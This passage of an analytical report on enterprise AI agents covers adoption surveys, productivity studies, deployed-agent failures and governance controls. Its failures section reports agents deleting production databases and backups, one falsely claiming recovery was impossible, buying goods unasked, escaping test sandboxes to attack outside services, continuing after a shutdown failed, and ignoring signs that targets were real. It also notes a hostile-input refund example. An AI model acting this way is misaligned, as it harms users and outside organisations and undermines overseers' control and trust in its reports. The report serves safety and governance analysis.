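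Adoption surveys can't directly test the forecast of project cancellations, because they count organisations that use agents, not projects that ended. If 100 companies each start five projects and cancel two, 40% of the projects are cancelled but all 100 companies still use agents. The forecast could therefore come true while adoption keeps rising. The cancellations also wouldn't necessarily be bad news, since companies run pilots to find out which projects to drop.

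The indirect evidence so far doesn't suggest that organisations are generally giving up on agents. McKinsey found that the share of large organisations with no agents fell slightly, when widespread abandonment should have raised it. About one respondent in ten said that operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of agents, which could lead to some cancellations but doesn't show how many there were. Databricks cites a much bleaker figure from a 2025 report by MIT's NANDA project, that 95% of generative AI pilots never reach production. That figure covers generative AI in general, and stalled pilots are not always cancelled.

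### Speed, size and type of work

The use of agents in large companies grew quickly in 2025. KPMG found that 11% of large US organisations used them in the first quarter and 33% in the second, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. KPMG's *Agent Deployment Accelerates as Organizations Build Confidence Through Early Wins* (2025) reports 42% for the third quarter. A KPMG release from March 2026 dates the 33% to 2024, which would imply slower growth, but the two reports from 2025 agree with each other. The threefold rise in one quarter is hard to take literally. Some executives may have started to describe software they already had as agents.

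Growth since then is less clear. KPMG's US rate was 54% in the first quarter of 2026 and 53% in the second, while KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) describes a significant move from experiments to active adoption worldwide over the same months. In October, Blake reported a new KPMG figure of 62% for large enterprises. The US samples were around 200, so the US figures are consistent with either a pause or slow growth.

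McKinsey's figures are probably the better guide, because its survey had a larger sample and used the same categories both times. The share of large organisations scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a little under a year, an increase of about half. Adoption has grown much more slowly than METR's time horizon, which was growing about tenfold a year by late 2026, though a share that starts at 27% could never grow tenfold.

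Large firms lead in AI use in nearly every survey, and in the United States the gap is widening. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 37% of firms with at least 250 employees use some form of AI, compared with about 20% of all firms. Between December 2025 and May 2026, use grew among firms with 20 or more employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. McKinsey found the same split for agents, though it measures size by revenue.

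As Allen points out, a larger firm is more likely to have someone using AI, which explains some of this gap. If every department had a 5% chance of using an agent, independently of the others, a firm with one department would have a 5% chance of counting as a user and a firm with ten would have a 40% chance, though it would not be using agents any more intensively. Among UK businesses that use AI, the ONS found that 17% of those with fewer than 10 employees used it extensively, compared with 9% of those with 250 or more. But the number of departments, which presumably changed little, can't explain why large organisations scaled up their agents over the past year while smaller ones did not.

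Agent adoption is most advanced in software work. McKinsey's respondents most often reported scaling agents in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, and 31% of those at technology companies reported scaling them in software engineering. Anthropic's figure of 86% for coding agents is consistent with this, even allowing for its choice of respondents. KPMG's first-quarter rates were 80% in technology, 47% in banking and 39% in asset management and private equity.

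The share of firms using any AI ranges from about 40% in the information sector to 14% in retail, according to the Census Bureau. Most large software companies now have agents, but it is probably still rare for a small shop to let one settle refunds by itself.

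## What agents change in output, quality and profit

A company can use agents in every department without producing more, so some researchers have measured output directly by counting code changes, finished tasks or product releases. Most compare people's output before and after they started using AI, or tasks done with and without it. Nearly all of this evidence is about software, because programmers' tools already record who changed what and when.

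### Trials with and without AI

Before coding agents spread, the measured productivity gains from AI were small. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) used a classifier to find AI-written code among more than 80 million contributions to open-source Python projects. By the end of 2024, AI had raised productivity by 3.6%, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. Experienced programmers got all the gain, although beginners used AI for more of their code.

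A randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 had a worse result. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026). The best models then had time horizons of only one or two hours, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's agents. The developers' mistake is still a good reason to prefer measurements to opinions.

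In August 2025, METR started a second trial with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new developers, it estimated a 4% cut, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group.

METR considers both figures unreliable and probably too low, because the people and tasks with most to gain from AI tended to drop out. Some developers refused to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several agents at once struggled to report how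 long each task took. METR concluded that newer models speed developers up, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure the gain.

Surveys avoid the problem of people dropping out, but they again rely on people to judge themselves accurately. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgement, gave the lowest estimates of any group. The estimate of 1.3 is also for a month when AI was slowing developers down in METR's trial, though the survey asked different people, and about value rather than speed.

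### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of when each developer used AI.

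The average active developer's output did double, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. But other things also changed at the company, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among other developers there whose use of AI stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30, while the comparison group goes from 20 to 24. The researchers would attribute the difference between 24 and 30, a gain of 25%, to AI.

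By this method, AI had raised developers' output to about 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more. The rest of the doubling in output came in early 2026, for everyone at once. Better models may have caused some of that, so He and colleagues estimate that AI raised output to between 1.5 and 2.09 times its earlier level. Two alternative methods, which compared developers only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use, but they are more confident that AI raises output than they are about the size of the gain.

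The gain was also uneven. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, though productive developers may just use AI more. The gain was 44% in projects created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where it could have been chance. The company put no limit on AI spending and had many new projects, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

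The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the gain doesn't seem to come from developers splitting their work into smaller pull requests, as they might if they knew their employer was counting them. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. However, agents can write more lines than a job needs, and nobody measured the value of the added code.

### What happened to code review

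The company now had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. Human review fell from 89% of pull requests to 68%, and reviews with a written comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Applying those rates to 1,000 pull requests from early 2025 and the equivalent 3,100 from the later period gives these approximate numbers.

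| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 390 | 650 |
| Approved by a person without comment, or otherwise reviewed without one | 500 | 1,460 |
| With no human review | 110 | 990 |

People were therefore reviewing and commenting on more code than before, but the amount of code that no colleague had looked at grew about ninefold.

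The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix within two weeks than with a new feature. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But someone has to notice a fault before they can undo it, and fewer people were looking for faults. A security hole or badly organised code may cause no trouble for a year, and AI-written pull requests rose most steeply after November 2025, only a few months before the data end. The data also included no records of outages or maintainability. Even at a steady rate, more pull requests mean more faults in total, and the number of reversals per developer rose to about 1.4 times its earlier level.

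A smaller case shows why human review can still matter when there are plenty of automatic tests. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes an 11-hour unattended run on one of Google's own projects, which has nearly 17,000 tests. Google's engineers shipped two of the agent's improvements, one of which cut a preparation step in long sessions by about 40%, and rejected four others in review. A company that merged everything would have shipped those four as well. Because Google published the account to promote the model, the four rejections are more informative than the two successes.

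### How gains shrink on the way to users

Pull requests are only a middle stage in making software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the stages before and after, using public activity and Microsoft's usage records for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Current developers who appear not to use AI would have been a less reliable comparison, because many of them use it privately.

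The study covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work on a task independently and return a result. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a numbered, packaged version of the software.

| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Level after adoption, compared with before |
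|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. The simplest explanation is that writing code is only part of developing software, and people still have to decide what to build, review the code and release it. Dubach puts coding at 25–35% of the work. If it takes 30% of a project's time, an agent that doubles the speed of coding shortens the project by 15%, and one that writes code instantly shortens it by 30%.

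Demirer and colleagues model this as a chain in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it, $X$, with human effort, $H$. A simplified version with equal weights is:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1-\frac{1}{\sigma}$$

Here $Y$ is the stage's output and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate $\sigma$ at 0.25, so $\rho$ is −3 and the inputs are poor substitutes. If $X$ doubles while people's effort stays the same, $Y$ rises by 21%. If that output passes to a second stage of the same kind, the gain falls to 9%, and to 4% after a third. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the first stage's output by only 26%.

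The equal weights are illustrative, and measured gains are larger than these partly because real agents now help with later stages too. The model still explains why a faster coding agent may do little for a company whose reviewers are already overloaded. It also suggests that the doubling He and colleagues observed would have shrunk further before reaching the company's customers.

The last stage is use. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and found that most had more new apps since mid-2025. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the four, and the share of new apps with almost no audience went up. It is unclear from the data whether these apps are worse or people need more time to discover them. Downloads also exclude software that companies write for themselves,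 such as a refund tool that could save a shop's staff hours every day.

### AI companies' records of their own agents

The companies that build agents are also among their heaviest users. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finished research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

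This is rapid progress on real work, but the success rate is well below what the test results suggest. With the slope used earlier, METR's curve for an agent with a 27-hour horizon predicts about 87% success on three-hour tasks. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI counts only unaided successes, so the other 54% includes tasks that a person helped to finish. OpenAI's tasks may also require knowledge of the company that METR's tests don't. Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents. They may have become better at picking suitable tasks or started to assign harder ones, and either would change the success rate even if the agents stayed the same.

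Success varied even more by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks writing the code that serves finished models to users. Monitoring mostly means recognising known signs of trouble, while serving code has to be both correct and fast under heavy use, which may explain part of the difference. A manager who knew only the 46% average would trust agents too little with monitoring and too much with serving code.

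Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). That leaves about 12% without human involvement, compared with OpenAI's 46%. The two figures aren't fairly comparable, since a code change is not a research task and one sentence of guidance may count as steering. Both show people involved in more than half of the work at companies with strong reasons to automate it.

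For an AI company, the equivalent of a release is a more capable model, and there too the gain seems much smaller than the gain in code, though still very large. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this implies at least a doubling of each researcher's effective output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

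The other companies' evidence is harder to interpret. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments each in August, but they had much more computing power, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October. But by 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was saying that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His interview is weaker evidence than a measured index, but the index may have missed a recent change.

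### Cost and profit

None of these studies measured profit. The company that He and colleagues studied spent $42 per developer on Claude Code in July 2025 and $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times over that period, so the AI cost per pull request rose more than tenfold, to roughly $19. That is still cheap if the changes are useful, because an engineer's time costs far more. But the $19 figure excludes time spent on review and the cost of any undiscovered faults.

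At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, or about $50,000 in a month of 21 working days. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but a customer whose researchers used as much AI would. At $50,000 a month, an agent can easily cost more than the person using it.

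The shrinking gains along the chain may help explain why, in McKinsey's survey, the share of organisations reporting profit from AI stayed flat while large companies scaled up their agents. More code increases a company's profit only if it brings in customers, allows higher prices or cuts costs. Similarly, if a refund agent saved each support employee an hour a day, the shop would gain financially only if it employed fewer people or used the freed hours for other valuable work.

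### Work outside software

There is much less evidence of this kind for other work, and most of it concerns assistants rather than agents. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer support staff as their company gave them an AI assistant at different times. The assistant suggested replies, and the employee decided what to send. Staff with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The gains went mainly to less experienced workers, while the most experienced gained little speed and their quality fell slightly. The study is careful, but it tested a tool that predates agents, so it can't show what happens when an AI sends replies that nobody has checked.

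Researchers at Harvard Business School studied 78 people who used AI for tasks outside their own expertise. According to O'Reilly, a technology publisher, AI helped all of them equally to come up with ideas, but people whose skills were far from the field did 13% worse than experts at carrying them out. This matters for agents because their users often have to judge work they couldn't have done themselves.

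In science, the slow stage may be laboratory work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps less in the laboratory. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) identifies checking as the new bottleneck, because agents can propose ideas faster than scientists can test them. Software companies have the same problem with code review, but a chemist can't establish that a new compound is safe by running automatic tests overnight.

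Field data can reveal this kind of problem where a benchmark can't, because a benchmark only scores the answer. A company's records may also show how long colleagues spent checking the answer, whether they stopped checking, and whether anyone used the result, but the records only help if they include the mistakes. Because people choose when and how to use AI, researchers also have to separate its effect from everything else that changed.

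Mistakes in software are usually easy to find and undo, but in other work they can stay hidden. If a refund agent wrongly refuses 2% of claims, some of the affected customers will complain, but others will give up and shop elsewhere. The shop would record faster decisions and lower payouts. To find the mistakes, it would have to pay someone to review a sample of refused claims.

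## Failures of deployed agents

Most well-documented failures of agents are dramatic ones, such as a deleted database, because someone saw the damage at once and wrote about it. A less obvious error, such as a wrongly refused refund, can go unnoticed for months.

### Replit and Operator in 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent 12 days building software with a coding agent from the company Replit, according to NDTV. The agent could change the live production database as well as the code. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing, but it deleted the database. It then reported that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and it worked, according to his posts, which LatestLY reproduced. He suspected that the agent had either fabricated its answer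 or lacked information about the recovery options, Fortune (2025) reported.

The lasting harm seems to have been small, but only because Lemkin ignored the agent's advice. The freeze was an instruction to the agent that no software enforced. A sandbox with no access to the real database would have prevented the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised Lemkin a refund and a post-mortem. Replit began separating development databases from production ones automatically, improved its rollback system and developed a mode that lets users plan changes without the agent making any.

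A few months earlier, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler had asked Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He gave it his address and his logins for grocery delivery services. In under ten minutes, Operator bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery, without asking him. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, reproduces Fowler's account.

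Fowler had asked Operator to find eggs, not to buy them, though the mention of delivery made the request slightly ambiguous. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase. It told The Washington Post that it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests that the same failure had happened in other cases. It promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous requests. A shop's payment system that required the customer's approval for every order would have stopped the purchase even though Operator did not ask.

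The eggs cost Fowler little, but both incidents would count equally as failures in a success rate. Rabanser and colleagues use them to argue for measuring the severity of failures separately. Suppose the refund agent overpays a customer by €50 once in 1,000 cases, and once in 100,000 cases deletes customer records that cost €1 million to replace. The overpayments cost the shop an average of €0.05 per case and the deletions €10, although the deletions are a hundred times rarer.

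### Deleted data in 2026

Replit's new safeguards covered only its own product, and similar deletions happened elsewhere. On 25 April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote that an agent had erased three months of customer data in nine seconds. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus. Crane blamed both products, but many people online held him responsible.

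The agent apparently found an access key in the company's code, used it to reach the production database, and deleted the backups as well. These details come from *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), a blog post about identity security for machines, and should be treated with caution. If they are right, two ordinary precautions would have limited the damage: a key that could not delete production data, and backups that the same key could not reach. The agent and the company would then both bear some of the blame, because the agent took a destructive action that nobody had asked for and the company had left it able to do so.

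In July 2026 a developer lost a database when Claude Opus 5 mistook the production environment for a test one. The agent had unlimited rights, and backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The Russian headline quotes the agent as reporting that the database was destroyed and that it was to blame. Cursor's agent had also apologised. Such confessions are poor evidence about causes, because the model writes them after the event in the same way as it writes any other text. Replit's agent, for example, stated just as clearly that the data was gone, although it could be recovered.

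Reports from later in the year are harder to assess. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that wiped a finished season. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers another case, in which Claude Code allegedly deleted the files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* appears to concern the same case. A junction is a link that makes a folder stored in one place appear in another, so a program that deletes the apparent copy may delete the original. An ordinary script written by a person can make the same mistake.

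*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes what happened when OpenAI's staff began to use a model trained for long tasks. The model's persistence helped it solve difficult problems but also gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted. OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its tests before deployment had missed, so it paused access and used the failures to design new tests. OpenAI could watch the model closely because its use was limited and internal. A customer might have taken longer to notice the same failures.

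### Agents that left test environments

The most serious incidents of 2026 happened in AI companies' own tests and training, not in customers' businesses. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in July thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and made its role public the next day, calling the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident", as Scientific American reported. A week later, OpenAI had found four other services its agents had breached, according to Fortune (2026).

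OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its test environments and extended its monitoring. In August it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It later acknowledged dozens more incidents. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in others agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

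OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. In four of those six, Claude reached the same organisation, where it obtained login details and access to several hundred rows of real data.

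In each test, the instructions told Claude to break into a fictional company's systems and said that it had no internet access. That was false, because Anthropic and an outside testing company, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the setup. Claude therefore took the real systems for part of the exercise, at least at first. Three models were involved, and they reacted differently when signs appeared that the targets were real:

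- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems but continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.
- An unreleased research model, the newest of the three, concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic finds the newest model's behaviour somewhat encouraging, but warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That is a reasonable account of the false instructions, but it fits Opus 4.7's behaviour less well, because the model continued after recognising that the systems were real. Anthropic also says that the safeguards on its public models, which it had switched off for these tests, would have blocked the behaviour.

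Checking the internet connection before the tests began, or watching the runs as they happened, could have prevented the incidents or caught them earlier. By September Anthropic had introduced real-time monitoring and stricter test environments, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests*. In October it reported that Claude had also submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions, both in tests and in internal use, and it cut off live web access for internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Some of the websites belonged to governments, according to Moon (2026) in *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*.

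Meta disclosed a similar test incident in August and blamed a mistake by an outside testing company, according to a news report reproduced in *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, Bloomberg reported in December.

### OpenAI's pause from 20 September to 1 October

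On 20 September, about a month after OpenAI's August improvements, an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot on the live internet, although it should have had access only to a stored copy of the web. Monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown system failed and the agent continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

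OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model "could not access the live internet" and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In this case the model could access the internet, and monitoring detected the problem but did not stop it.

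OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that other agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites during the summer. In one case, agents collected public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and posted it elsewhere online without being asked. The Commission said the agents had accessed no nonpublic information (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

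The pause ended on 1 October. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's new arrangements. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that a central system can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

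These changes address what went wrong in September, but the next failure may be different. The 35 seconds start only when a person or program gives the order to stop. If monitoring again took 15 minutes to raise an alarm, an agent would have almost 16 minutes to act. The agent at PocketOS reportedly needed nine seconds. A fast stop can limit a long attack, but preventing a single destructive command requires denying the agent permission to run it.

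### Why the agents could do so much damage

The table groups the better-documented cases under four causes. "Too much access" covers permissions people granted and access an agent gained because a barrier failed.

| Case | Too much access | Unclear or false instructions | No effective approval step | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Yes | No, the freeze was explicit | Yes | No, the rollback worked |
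| Operator, early 2025 | Partly, it had Fowler's logins | Partly | Yes | Partly, the eggs arrived |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes, if the backups went too |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Partly, some data was lost |
| Anthropic's tests, reported July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, outsiders' data was exposed |
| OpenAI's training run, September 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, the agent's messages had left the company |

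Too much access is the most common cause of these failures, and it helps explain why a more capable model might not have prevented the damage. A better model may be less likely to confuse a test database with a real one, but any model with unlimited rights can still make that mistake. A more capable model may also find more ways to use the access it has.

A fifth possible cause, hostile input, is missing from the table. An attacker can hide instructions in material that an agent reads, for instance by writing in a complaint that the shop's manager has already approved a €5,000 refund. None of the six cases appears to have started this way, but that is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a company may not notice an attack or may prefer not to publish it.

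The categories overlap, and often any one of several controls would have been enough. A separate test database, a required approval or a reliable backup would each have spared Lemkin most of his trouble. It is therefore more useful to ask which control would have been cheapest to add beforehand than which missing control caused the deletion. For a small company, the cheapest is probably a backup the agent can't alter or delete.

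### How common such failures are

These cases show that agents with broad access can cause serious damage, but not how often they do. Ten deleted databases in a year would be alarming if companies had given agents that kind of access 1,000 times, but much less so if they had done it 100 million times. People delete production databases too. Lemkin recalled that around 2005, his technology chief's first rule was never to touch the production database. To find out whether agents are more dangerous than engineers, researchers would need to know how often each makes this mistake with the same access.

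Anthropic's review is unusual because it reports the total number of runs, so readers can calculate a rate. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the tests asked Claude to attack systems and left out its usual safeguards, which probably made harm more likely than in office work. The six runs also weren't independent, since four involved the same target and all six depended on the same mistake about internet access.

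Companies decide which of their own incidents to publish. OpenAI set out voluntary rules for this in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, released on 16 September with six reports covering the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) write in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company also introduced a new process for staff to report problems internally. A company that searches its records thoroughly and publishes the results will look worse than one that doesn't search. The affected organisations can't be relied on to report incidents themselves, because they may not know that anything happened. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations its models reached, and neither had noticed.

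Outside investigators can add to a company's own account of a failure. In August, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's own 37-page report, published the same day, left some matters out, according to Fortune (2026). But investigators and companies don't always agree on basic facts. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to break into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the department found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases.

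After Anthropic's July disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". The later disclosures make a pattern in AI companies' tests much more plausible. They are weaker evidence about an insurance company's agent, because nobody has told that agent to attack anything and a person usually checks its work.

### What incident databases can count

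Incident databases collect cases like these. The AI Incident Database's entry on Operator, which is based on one newspaper column, classifies the purchase as an unintentional failure after deployment. This helps readers find similar cases, but the entry doesn't include the number of purchases Operator handled correctly, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate. In the same column, Fowler wrote that Operator had saved him from a misleading offer by the internet provider Comcast.

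The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise news reports. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (OECD, 2025) refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin had recovered his data, so a count of irreversible failures based on the monitor would wrongly include this one. The monitor also lists Anthropic's test incidents, in *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (OECD, 2026), so a total of its entries would mix failures in laboratories with failures in customers' businesses.

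News reports contain errors. Mallett (2026) states in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that Anthropic operates Cursor, but Anthropic only supplied the model. Anyone using such reports to count incidents by company would attribute this one to the wrong firm.

A rising count of reported incidents could mean that agents fail more often, that more people use them, or that journalists have become more interested in them. If the number of agents grew tenfold in a year and reported incidents grew fivefold, the rate per agent would have halved, assuming people reported the same share of incidents in both years. Incident databases are better suited to learning what can go wrong than to measuring how often it does. A company about to give an agent access to its database can learn more from the entry on Replit than from the total number of entries.

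### The outages of November 2026

People can also easily blame AI for failures it didn't cause. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, November 2026) reported that many people suspected AI. But officials and the companies said there was no evidence that a cyberattack had caused the outages or that they were connected, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its own.

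The timing alone was weak evidence of a common cause. Large organisations have outages regularly, so some will fall in the same week by chance, and journalists will find more of them once they start looking. To attribute an outage to an agent, investigators would need a record showing that an agent issued the command that caused it.

AI may still have contributed indirectly, even if no agent malfunctioned. Organisations were hurrying to fix security flaws that AI had found, and hurried fixes can break things. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such fixes.

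## Controls inside organisations

In most of the failures above, an agent could do more than its job required and could act without approval. Organisations have controls for both problems, many of them adapted from those used for employees and ordinary software. Each control applies at a particular stage of an agent's lifecycle, and the shop's refund agent would need most of them.

### An owner, an identity and limited permissions

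The shop starts by entering the agent in an inventory of every agent it runs. The entry names an owner and lists the agent's purpose, the model and tools it uses, and the data it can reach. When the return period changes, staff can then see from the entry that the agent's policy document needs updating and who is responsible for it. Writing the entry takes minutes, but keeping the inventory complete is harder. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) describes an AI leader who discovered that the organisation had no clear list of the AI tools and models it was running. Employees can also start using a tool without telling anyone. *Agentic AI adoption is outpacing governance* (Wilson, 2026) reports a survey by the business software company SAP in which 56% of Canadian organisations said staff used unapproved AI tools at least occasionally.

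The agent then gets its own account in the shop's systems. If it used an employee's account, the payment records would show that employee's name beside every refund the agent made, and the shop couldn't cut off the agent without locking out the employee too.

The account should have only the permissions the job needs, a principle security engineers call least privilege. The refund agent can read orders and the refund policy and refund the card that paid, but it can't delete orders or send money to a new bank account. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), a design for governing AI across a whole company, describes a similar customer-support agent. That agent may call a tool with wider permissions than the employee it works for even when its model follows its instructions exactly, so a better model would not solve the problem.

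Tight permissions also block some legitimate work. If a customer's card has expired, for example, an employee has to take over and refund the customer another way, and every such case gives the shop a reason to widen the agent's access. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and IBM all sell products for parts of this work, such as agent registries and agent identities. But as Sure points out, large companies usually run AI from several suppliers, so one supplier's registry may not list every agent.

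### Tests before release

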